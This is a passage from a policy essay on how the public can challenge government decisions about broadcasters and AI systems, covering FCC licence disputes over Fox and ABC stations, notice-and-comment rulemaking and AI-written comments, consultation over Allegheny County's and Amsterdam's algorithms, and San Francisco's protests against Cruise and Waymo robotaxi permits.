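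On July 14, 2026, the group asked the D.C. Circuit for a writ of mandamus, an order that would compel the FCC to decide. Former Republican chairman Alfred Sikes and former Democratic commissioner Ervin Duggan supported the group, according to NewsDirect's *FCC Veterans File Amicus Supporting Media and Democracy Project* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case* reports that the court ordered the FCC to respond in October. In November the FCC asked the judges to reject the request, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*.

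The group argues that the FCC must treat similar cases alike, and that the Commission had put these four in one docket and decided them on the same day. The comparison is imperfect because the other three complaints were about programmes the stations had broadcast, and the reopening orders mention "station-specific conduct". That could justify denying the Fox petition again, but not leaving it unanswered. A denial by the commissioners would at least have allowed the group to appeal. Carr replied to a congressional inquiry about the different treatment, but according to the Media and Democracy Project his letter did not explain why the Fox case had stayed closed.

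### The order to renew eight licences early

Disney's ABC owns eight local stations whose licences were due for renewal between 2028 and 2031. On April 28, 2026, the FCC ordered all eight to apply within 30 days. It used a rule that lets it demand an early application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation".

The FCC was investigating Disney's diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, which it suspected of discriminating in employment. In its order, quoted in TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*, the FCC said that the company had "purported to respond" to two letters of inquiry and that further action was appropriate.

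But the order came one day after Trump called for ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host who often mocked him. In its later lawsuit, ABC (2026) called the order unprecedented and said that applications like these usually take months to prepare. The FCC's May notice cites one other early-renewal order, against Bridge News, dated the day before ABC's.

Carr has said that concerns about racial discrimination prompted the review. In the notice, the FCC makes a broader case for supervising broadcasters, similar to Burger's in the WLBT case. It argues that stations owe their communities a service in return for free and exclusive use of a channel, and now also points out that other companies pay billions for spectrum at auction. It quotes Burger's 1969 opinion, which called broadcasters "temporary permittees" of a great public resource.

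This is a respectable argument, and the WLBT petitioners depended on it. If the FCC never examined a station's record, the duty to serve the public would mean very little. The question in the ABC case was whether the Commission was enforcing that duty or punishing a broadcaster for its programmes.

In a statement that the FCC published, Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the Commission, called the order the FCC's "most egregious" violation of the First Amendment to date. ABC's stations filed their applications under protest in May. Winslow reports in *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'* that their objection quoted Republican senator Ted Cruz, who had called one of Carr's threats to broadcasters "dangerous as hell".

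### A petition to deny that asked for renewal

The applications gave outsiders an opportunity to object. A coalition of conservative groups petitioned the FCC to refuse renewal because of ABC's alleged bias, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed comments on the other side. The ACLU, Future of Free Speech, Knight First Amendment Institute and National Coalition Against Censorship also filed comments, arguing in *Early License Renewal Applications of Disney's ABC Stations* (2026) that protected speech had motivated the review.

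In June two advocacy groups, Media Action Center and Frequency Forward, used a petition to deny to ask the FCC to renew all eight licences immediately and without conditions. They also warned that they would seek to have the licences revoked if Disney accepted limits on its editorial independence to win approval. The Desk's *Groups file formal petition to deny over FCC’s probes into Disney, ABC* (2026) reports that the groups attached declarations from viewers in each of the eight markets: New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Philadelphia, San Francisco, Houston, Raleigh-Durham and Fresno.

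Supporting ABC in a comment would have been much easier for the groups, but their lawyer, Arthur Belendiuk, explained that comments "do not compel the agency to act". A party can see the filings, answer them and appeal the decision. The groups also promised to publish any communications the parties had outside the official docket, to discourage a private deal.

They had reason to worry about one. In December 2024 Disney had agreed to pay $16 million, including legal fees, to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought against ABC News. A company that fears for its licences may give up programmes its viewers want. ABC's lawyers later told a court that it had already done so. They said it had put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television, and that "The View", a daytime talk show, had stopped inviting candidates before the 2026 elections. ABC needed to show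 that the review had harmed it, so it had an interest in blaming the FCC for these decisions. But if its account is right, viewers lost candidate interviews on television before the Commission ruled on anything.

The tactic has a legal weakness, because a petition to deny is supposed to show that renewal would be against the public interest, and these petitioners wanted renewal. The FCC could reply that their objection to a deal was hypothetical until Disney made one. If the FCC granted the renewals without conditions, the petitioners would have nothing to appeal. If it attached conditions, they would still need to show a personal injury to get into court. A viewer who could no longer watch a particular programme would have a better claim than someone who objected to the deal on principle.

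### Disney's lawsuit and the November ruling

Disney, ABC and the stations sued the FCC on August 18 in the federal trial court in Washington. The two viewer groups asked to join the case six days later. They too wanted the early review to end, but Disney opposed their request, and Judge Loren AliKhan denied it on October 5.

The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* shows that she accepted friend-of-the-court briefs from press-freedom organisations, former FCC officials, the Center for American Rights, two Republican campaign committees and an individual, Kenneth Newman. Such a brief is much like a comment to an agency. The viewer groups' petition at the FCC did not make them parties to the lawsuit, where the dispute over the licences was now taking place.

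The FCC argued first that the trial court had no jurisdiction, because Congress had sent challenges to FCC orders to the appeals courts. The agency had also made no decision on the renewals. Carr summed up this position by saying that Disney had sued "at the wrong time in the wrong court" (quoted in Hearn, 2026, *Disney Is Fighting FCC ‘At the Wrong Time in the Wrong Court’*).

The government's lawyers said the Commission needed the applications to get more information for its discrimination inquiry. They argued that an injunction would "hobble" that inquiry, in a filing quoted in MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. After a hearing on October 6, AliKhan let both sides file briefs on how else the FCC could obtain evidence. Disney replied that the Commission had passed over less intrusive options (Katz, 2026, *ABC Says FCC Used License Renewals to Retaliate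 Against Disney*).

On November 25 AliKhan refused to dismiss the lawsuit and granted a preliminary injunction that halted the early review, writing that it was "not a close case". NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and found that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". Disney had responded to every question in the diversity investigation, which weakened the FCC's claim that it needed early applications to get answers. She also rejected the argument that ABC had to wait for a decision, because the review itself could do harm: the threat of losing a licence was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

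The ruling is preliminary. AliKhan found only that ABC would probably win, and Carr has said the FCC will appeal, according to Butts (2026) in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*. An appeals court could still accept the argument about jurisdiction without deciding whether the Commission had retaliated.

ABC got its injunction 99 days after it sued. By then, the Media and Democracy Project had waited more than three years for a final decision on Fox 29. ABC had a constitutional claim of its own and could afford leading lawyers, while the viewers could not appeal until the FCC finished its proceeding.

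### When officials choose which petitions to pursue

The WLBT petitioners faced a passive regulator, but in 2026 the president was publicly demanding action against ABC, and conservative petitioners were asking the FCC to take it. Such petitions can make a political attack look like a response to public demand.

The loose definition of the public interest makes this easier. Almost any broadcaster has critics who think it serves the public badly, so officials can usually find a complaint against a broadcaster they dislike. The clearest evidence is from January 2025, when the FCC revived three complaints about coverage that Trump's supporters considered unfair to him but left the petition against Fox closed.

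Democrats could misuse the same power. The Fox 29 petitioners asked the FCC under Rosenworcel, a Democrat, to examine the owners of a conservative news channel over its election coverage. A court had found the statements false, which gave the petitioners a stronger case than an accusation of bias would have, but a hearing could still have frightened other broadcasters. Rosenworcel's staff rejected the petition along with the complaints from the right.

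Still, the FCC ordered the ABC review itself, and the conservative groups filed their petitions afterwards. Its stated reason was the ban on discrimination, a much more definite rule than the public-interest test, so it did not rely on that vague test alone. A narrower test would make it harder to refuse a licence over a broadcaster's opinions, but it would not stop officials from using a legitimate rule as a pretext. Fixed renewal dates would have protected ABC better, because the FCC could not have called in all eight licences a day after the president complained about a comedian. A deadline for the commissioners to rule would have been more useful to the Fox 29 petitioners, who could then have appealed even if the commissioners refused their petition.

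## Required public comment: federal rulemaking, Allegheny County and Amsterdam

A comment in a licensing case does not compel the FCC to act, as the lawyer for ABC's viewers pointed out. Notice-and-comment rulemaking does require an agency to answer significant comments on a proposed rule, but many decisions to use AI never go through that procedure. When a public agency consults people about an AI system, it often decides for itself whom to ask and whether to reply.

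### How notice and comment works

Congress set out the procedure for federal rulemaking in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that wants to make a binding rule publishes a proposal with its reasons and a deadline for comments, and anyone may send in written "data, views, or arguments". Commenters don't need a lawyer or a personal stake. The agency considers the comments, decides whether to keep, change or drop the proposal, and explains its choices when it publishes any final rule.

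The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but the courts have demanded much more. In *Home Box Office v. FCC*, a 1977 case about cable television, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the right to comment would mean little if an agency could ignore the comments. Agencies must therefore answer significant comments, roughly those that raise a relevant point that would call for changing the rule if correct. An agency may need a page to answer a single letter that finds an error in a cost estimate, but only a sentence to answer ten thousand letters that simply oppose the rule.

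Once the rule is final, someone with standing can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary or capricious". The judges compare the comments with the agency's answers and generally do not decide whether the rule is wise. Challengers can usually rely on a point that somebody else raised in the comments, so a resident's comment may help a state government or trade association win a case that the resident could not have afforded to bring.

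The threat of a lawsuit makes agencies careful, but also slow. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard for fine particles, processing 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page explanation. Caputo adds that agencies give priority to sophisticated commenters whose objections hint at a lawsuit. Agencies have a duty to answer everybody's comments, but they have most reason to fear people who can afford to sue to enforce it.

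Notice and comment applies to rules, so an agency that buys a chatbot or starts scoring benefit claims with a model usually doesn't have to seek public comment unless it also changes a rule. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" that would partly close this gap by requiring a new public process when an update to an AI system amounts to amending the rule the system applies. If an updated model began to demand more medical evidence from disability claimants, for example, the agency might have to treat the update as a rule change.

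### Do comments change rules?

An influential study by Susan Webb Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee covered more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) summarises the study as finding that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not.

Fan and Yao broke EPA rules down into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and compared each one before and after the comment period. Their sample had 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings, 29 of which yielded 12,243 usable obligations. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest.

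That gap of 17.5 percentage points may reflect a tendency for controversial rules to change more, rather than the influence of comments. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for a heavily discussed obligation, but the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no effect. Most of the obligations the EPA revised had attracted no comments. Whether people were for or against an obligation also made little difference. The EPA revised 62 per cent of those with at least one opponent and 68 per cent of those with at least one supporter, which suggests that it was not deciding by tallying comments for and against.

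One of Fan and Yao's results seems to conflict with the Yackees' finding. Organisations were the majority of commenters on 87 per cent of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA merely reworded, but on only 57 per cent of those it changed in substance. This comparison is too weak to show that individuals have more influence than businesses, because it rests on 116 obligations from different rulemakings and they had to guess from comment titles which comments came from organisations.

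Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026 for *DOCKET*, and used language models to match them with agency responses and rule changes. They linked about 18 per cent of all comments to a response. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent. They adopted wording from 11 per cent of the matched comments on provisions they modified and 26 per cent of those on provisions they added.

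Shared wording is better evidence of influence than a rule that merely changed after people commented on it. But an agency may have heard the same wording in a meeting, and these percentages leave out provisions that it kept unchanged. People who checked a sample of the supposed borrowings also confirmed only 80 per cent of them. Agencies often answer comments without changing the rule. Fan and Yao cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the text in response.

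Different groups also write about different things. Spangher and colleagues found that 63 per cent of industry's claims were mainly about economic costs and 67 per cent of law firms' were mainly about legal authority. Agencies have a legal duty to address both subjects. Individuals wrote about the environment, health, fairness and much else. Nearly 10 per cent of their comments were technical, compared with 30 per cent of all comments. An individual's description of living near a polluting plant may be important evidence, but an agency can dismiss it more easily than a claim that the agency lacks authority to act.

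Organised campaigns try to make up for this with numbers, without much success. Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than 1,000 mass campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings and found the agency less responsive to them than to other comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in comments on federal AI policy, excluded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them from individuals. That made sense for a study of citations, but an agency that used the same filter would lose most of what ordinary people told it.

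### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

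About 8.5 million of the comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry had secretly funded. The industry paid marketing firms to find supporters, but the firms fabricated them. According to the legal news site Law&Crime, the comments used real people's names and personal details without their knowledge or consent. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* (2021) quotes the Attorney General's report on one comment in favour of repeal, submitted in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

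Three of the firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to NextTV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. A 19-year-old college student who wanted to keep the rules used software to submit a further 7.7 million comments under invented names, as Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* reports. The Attorney General could not trace the rest.

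The two largest batches of fake comments took opposite sides and were nearly equal in size, and neither seems to have had much effect. The FCC had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived, and approved it in December. A few detailed comments had more effect. Santa Clara County, California, and others had warned that slower connections could endanger public safety, and in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) the D.C. Circuit held that the Commission had not properly addressed this concern. The court upheld most of the repeal but sent that issue and two others back to the FCC, which considered them in 2020 and kept the repeal.

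The county's comment served its legal purpose by forcing the agency to consider a problem it had passed over, although the result did not change. The fake comments did harm by using people's names without permission and by making the docket useless as a measure of what the public wanted.

### Comments written with AI

Copied text used to give mass campaigns away. Software can now write a different letter for each sender.

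In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject rules setting fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. District staff had expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Board members usually receive a handful of comments on an agenda item. Before this vote, more than 20,000 messages opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform".

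People inside the agency thought the messages had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to a *Los Angeles Times* story that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Other factors may also have influenced it. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

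Nobody has established how the campaign used AI or how many of the messages were fake. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people to find its senders. The agency wrote to roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing about the message. Those replies are enough to justify an investigation, but five are too few to estimate what share of the 20,000 messages were fraudulent.

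There have been similar cases elsewhere. Residents of the San Francisco Bay Area told reporters that they had never written comments submitted to their air district under their names. In North Carolina, county commissioners grew suspicious of a series of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for possible grounds for objection and writes the letter. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159* (2026).

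Banning AI-written comments would be a mistake. The AI tool Objector could overwhelm a planning office with objections, but it also gives residents without a lawyer some of the help that developers pay for. A comment is fraudulent if no real person agreed to send it, which can be hard to tell from the text.

California adopted roughly this distinction in September 2026. The state's announcement, Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), presents the new law as a rule that comments at local meetings must come from real people. Under the statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system also does not count as a "person" for records requests or state rulemaking. Nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a human took part, but people may still use AI for their own comments as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent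 with ordinary participation.

Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it made participation harder without doing much about fraud. Their criticism holds for the South Coast campaign. If 20,000 residents each agreed to send one AI-written message, the limit on volume would not obviously stop them. If they did not agree, the agency would still have to contact them to find out. The law lets agencies use AI-detection tools, but these can only help show that a machine wrote a message.

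AI could also distort sincere comments. Spangher and colleagues asked five language models to comment on proposals in 558 rulemakings and compared the results with human comments. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a human one. In their basic form, four of the five models agreed least with labour unions. GPT-5-mini opposed a proposal outright in 5 per cent of its claims, compared with 30 per cent for people, and its claims rarely drew on experience. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter opposing a rule could easily end up sending a request for amendments instead. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

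### A proposal for guided comments

Caputo's article proposes that agencies provide the AI themselves, in three layers. The first would explain a proposed rule in plain language, with a chatbot that answers questions and cites the documents behind its answers. The second would help people turn a worry into a usable comment by asking how the rule affects them, which part they dispute, what evidence they have and what they would prefer. The third would group comments by issue, so the agency could answer each group and disclose how much weight it gave to form letters.

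The plan addresses a real weakness, since many people know something useful about a rule's effects but cannot write in a form that an agency has to answer. But it would also let the agency that wrote the rule help write the objections to it. Caputo sees the danger of propaganda and suggests independent checks on the chatbot's output, a duty to present credible alternatives, and a right to sue if the agency breaks these principles. People could still send an ordinary letter. Caputo also warns of fake comments, better tools for richer commenters, and agencies' dependence on the companies that supply the system.

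The second layer carries the greatest risk. Caputo suggests it could help people understand when they have no relevant objection. If a chatbot wrongly told someone this, the person would probably give up, and the docket would have no record of the error. An agency that tries the idea should at least keep the original wording beside the edited version and record how many people start a comment but don't submit it.

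Parts of the third layer already exist. Spangher and colleagues count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. The duty to answer offers some protection, because the agency must still reply to a significant comment that a model leaves out of its summary, and a challenger can show a court the original.

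### Allegheny County's family screening tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, did not have to follow federal notice-and-comment rules for its Allegheny Family Screening Tool, so it could choose whom to consult and what to record. The county has used the tool since August 2016 when someone calls its hotline to allege child maltreatment. The tool scores the family's risk from data the county already holds, and staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate.

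*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines the official record of that consultation. The county said community engagement had been "a priority" and that it had held six meetings about the project, three of them at an early stage to hear from "key external stakeholders". An evaluation identified these stakeholders as the department's own staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents Pandey and Saxena studied names a family affected by the tool as a participant.

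Some of these professionals knew the families well and may have spoken up for them. But a service provider may depend on county funding, and none of them risked having their own children investigated because of a score. Allegheny's list would have had trouble meeting the WLBT court's standard, which asked for representatives with real roots in the audience.

The meetings dealt with questions such as whether the tool would collect new data about families. Presenters answered that it used only data the county already owned. In research that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, affected families raised a more basic objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children because families that rely on public services leave more records for it to use. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, had led the tool's development. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing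 that the county had received, considered or rejected the objection.

An ethical review commissioned by the county found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate predictive instrument. This addresses which tool to use, but not whether a county should score families in this way. Racial disparity was a practical problem too. According to a 2022 study that Pandey and Saxena cite, the algorithm on its own would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in the rate of cases selected for investigation, which staff reduced to 9 per cent by using their own judgment.

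Pandey and Saxena call the general pattern a "legibility trap". An agency records participation in categories it chose in advance, such as the number of meetings, and none of them covers the objection that the system should not exist. Broadcasters' ascertainment reports had a similar fault. The evidence is limited, because someone may have raised that objection at a meeting even though there is no record of it. If so, the county never had to explain why it disagreed.

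Putting an objection on the record does not always change the decision. In 2020, Detroit residents told the city council that police face recognition was racially biased, and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit was using it on Black residents. After hearing these objections, the council extended the contract for the technology.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people its model would be used to assess. Dutch law requires municipalities to involve welfare clients in policy, and the city has a Participation Council of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other lay members. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun investigated the case in 2025 for MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*.

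Smart Check was meant to flag welfare applications that might contain fraud or mistakes and send them to investigators. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose scoring people could inspect. An early version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than other applicants, so the team reweighted the training data to reduce the gap.

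The Participation Council was deeply worried about discrimination and about what a mistaken investigation would do to people already in a precarious position. The Dutch tax authority had recently wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from migrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. The council also distrusted the whole idea of using an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help, and better training data could not remove that distrust. The city heard these objections and went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

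The pilot lasted about three months. Smart Check flagged more applications than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigation. Bias had also returned, this time against Dutch nationals and women, whom the model wrongly flagged more often. In November 2023 the city ended the project and left the work to its caseworkers.

Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the model on a small scale and stopping when it failed. The council's objections probably made officials more cautious, but the city stopped because of the results. If Smart Check had been accurate and even-handed, the city would probably have kept it, and the council members who objected to the idea itself could not have prevented that.

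Pandey and Saxena write that a single case would disprove their argument if it showed good consultation alone, without outside legal authority, making a public agency accountable to a community for an AI system it had deployed. Amsterdam comes close, but its officials acted on their own measurements and were free to ignore the clients.

Oakland, California, gives residents a stronger position. Before the police can buy a surveillance technology, the city council must approve it, after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. Its right to be consulted is also hard to use without documents, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding some that it had asked for.

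### What federal agencies must do about high-impact AI

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about 12 per cent, as high-impact, according to Caputo. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies, sets the rules for these uses.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) consulted the public on a draft of its memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The draft drew 208 written submissions in about a month, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), and OMB published a response to them. The final memo set minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety, including consulting affected communities. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21,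 *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

The current memo still tells agencies to seek feedback on high-impact AI, where appropriate, from "end users and the public", and to take it into account. Unlike rulemaking, it does not require them to respond. The new wording could also matter, because the end user of a fraud-detection model is usually a caseworker. An agency could collect plenty of feedback and, like Allegheny County, hear very little from the people it scores.

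Other parts of the memo are firmer. According to the law firm Hunton, agencies must offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions and must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements. They may waive a requirement, but must publish the waiver with a justification.

These requirements apply only if the agency first decides that a system is high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). If an agency follows that advice, these requirements don't oblige it to ask applicants for their views on the system.

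A member of the public cannot sue to enforce M-25-21, because the memo is an instruction from the White House to agencies and only Congress can create a private right of action. OMB can press an agency to comply, and members of Congress can question the agency. Someone who loses a benefit or a job can appeal that decision or sue under another law, such as a ban on discrimination, but the agency's failure to consult the public would not be sufficient grounds by itself.

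## Formal protests against robotaxi permits in San Francisco

To sell rides in driverless cars in California, a company needs permission from two state agencies, and anyone may file a formal protest with one of them. This protest procedure is probably the closest thing in AI to a petition to deny, because a regulator must approve the deployment and an objector who loses can go to court. San Francisco used it in 2023 against Cruise, then controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company.

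### Two agencies and one right to protest

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads. It approves the places, hours, speeds and weather in which the car may drive, and it can suspend a permit if it considers the cars unsafe. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies that carry passengers. A robotaxi company needs the DMV's permit first, and then sends the CPUC a Passenger Safety Plan, which explains how it will, for example, help riders find the right car or deal with a hostile person outside it.

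A company applies by "advice letter", a procedure modelled on the one utilities use. The commissioners vote on its first application to sell driverless rides. Later changes normally go to the staff, who check only whether the new plan meets the Commission's existing rules.

Any person or organisation may protest within 20 days, without having to show an injury. The restrictions are on what they may argue. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists six permitted grounds:

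- the company did not give proper notice;
- approval would break a law or a CPUC order, or has no basis in one;
- the application contains material errors or omissions;
- the same request is already pending in a formal proceeding;
- the request needs a formal hearing or is otherwise unsuitable for an advice letter;
- the request is unjust, unreasonable or discriminatory, unless arguing this would reopen an earlier CPUC order.

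A protest also can't rely on policy objections to a request that follows the CPUC's existing rules. The Commission wrote its rules for paid driverless rides in 2020, before it had much experience with such rides. If a city discovered a problem in 2022, the CPUC could reply that it had settled the matter in 2020.

The CPUC summarises the protests it receives and gives its reasons for rejecting them. If the staff approve an application over a protest, the protester can ask the commissioners to review the decision, then apply for a rehearing, and finally go to a state court.

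### What San Francisco reported

Cruise and Waymo both applied in December 2022 to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Both could already offer such rides for free. Cruise could also charge for them in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and Waymo could charge if a safety driver was in the car. A refusal would therefore have cost the companies revenue without taking their cars off the streets.

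Two city transport agencies and the Mayor's Office of Disability protested against both applications. Their case against Cruise, in the SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), relied heavily on emergency calls. Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, people called 911 to report 92 separate incidents in which a driverless car stopped unexpectedly in the road. Most of the cars were Cruise's. Some blocked buses or trams, others got in the way of firefighters, and one drove over a fire hose.

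The city acknowledged that its case against Waymo was weaker, because most of the incidents had not involved Waymo's cars. But it lacked the data to tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less. The companies had claimed confidentiality for much of what they reported to the CPUC, so the public could see only redacted versions.

San Francisco asked the CPUC to restrict robotaxi service, not ban it. The city wanted the CPUC to keep the service out of downtown and out of peak hours, let the fleets grow only in fixed steps, and give the public 30 days to examine new performance data before any expansion.

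The fire department did not join the protests, but its chief, Jeanine Nicholson, spoke at a hearing three days before the vote. Liedtke of the Associated Press reported that she cited 55 written reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responses and said the cars were "not ready for prime time". The Teamsters (2023), a union that represents drivers, reported nearly 70 safety incidents in the city that year. These figures overlap and give no rate per mile, so they show that the problem was real but not how often a typical car caused it.

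### Who spoke for disabled people and for workers?

Cruise's application drew 39 letters of support and Waymo's drew 38, while each drew one joint protest and two letters of concern. The supporters included chambers of commerce, technology trade groups, charities for older people and several disability organisations.

Disabled people were divided over the permits for practical reasons. The American Council of the Blind supported both companies, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported on the day of the vote that several blind people spoke in favour. Several wheelchair users spoke against, because the cars could not accommodate them and a human taxi driver can help a passenger in and out. Disability Rights California had protested against Cruise's first application in 2021, as Cruise (2021) acknowledged in its reply. No single group could have spoken for all of these people. Unlike the FCC,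 which could choose among viewers' groups, the CPUC did not have to choose one, because anybody could write in.

Unions were also divided. The Teamsters called the eventual approval irresponsible and undemocratic, while a local branch of the electrical workers' union supported Cruise.

### Why the CPUC approved both applications

The commissioners approved both applications 3–1 on August 10, 2023, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). They accepted the staff's finding that San Francisco had not raised proper grounds for a protest, because its arguments either rested on policy or would have reopened the 2020 rules. The staff therefore reclassified each protest as a "response", the same category as a letter of support.

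The Commission discussed the city's arguments anyway and agreed with many of them. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's application, called the unplanned stops and the interference with firefighters hazards to passengers and the public. But the 2020 rules set no standard for how well the cars had to perform, and the DMV was responsible for whether they drove safely. The CPUC set no limits on area, hours or fleet size. It took the same view of the city's protest against Waymo's application in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023).

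The CPUC also found the city's evidence too weak. San Francisco had calculated that Cruise's cars were in injury collisions much more often than human drivers, apparently from four collisions in an estimated 790,000 miles. The CPUC objected that three of the four happened with a safety driver in the car, and that in three of the four another vehicle had hit the back of Cruise's car. It also thought the sample was much too small, which was fair, because four collisions in 790,000 miles are statistically compatible with a true rate between about 1.4 and 13 per million miles.

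The CPUC accepted small numbers more readily when they favoured Cruise. It found the company's record under its existing permit encouraging because Cruise had reported only five collisions, none with injuries, but the CPUC did not give the mileage. It also wrote that no reported incident had harmed anyone, although its appendix describes a crash in June 2022 after which people in a driverless Cruise car and a Toyota received medical treatment. The CPUC may have meant only incidents during paid service, but it did not say so.

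San Francisco had trouble getting evidence for its case, much like viewers who needed a station's files to prove theirs. The CPUC did not require companies to report unplanned stops, so the city collected 911 calls. The Commission then described the incidents the city cited as "anecdotes" and invited it to help design better data collection in a separate rulemaking.

The CPUC's position is defensible. Cruise and Waymo had met the published requirements, and inventing new ones whenever somebody protests is unfair to applicants. A rulemaking also lets all the companies and cities affected by a change comment on it. But the Commission did not adopt new reporting rules until November 2024, fifteen months after the vote. It could have asked the companies to accept temporary limits until then, or postponed the vote, as the city had proposed.

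### How Cruise lost its permits

On August 16, the SFMTA (2023) and two other city agencies asked the CPUC to suspend its approval of Cruise's expansion. The next night, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency. About a day after the crash, Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. The city had been asking for a limit on fleet size for months.

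On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at their first meeting about the accident. Under the CPUC's rules, the DMV suspension automatically suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers too. Cruise never resumed paid driverless rides, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

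The accident and Cruise's account of it, not the protests, therefore changed the outcome. It is also unclear whether a successful protest would have prevented the accident, because Cruise would still have had the DMV's permission to drive downtown as long as it did not charge passengers.

### The city's lawsuit against the CPUC

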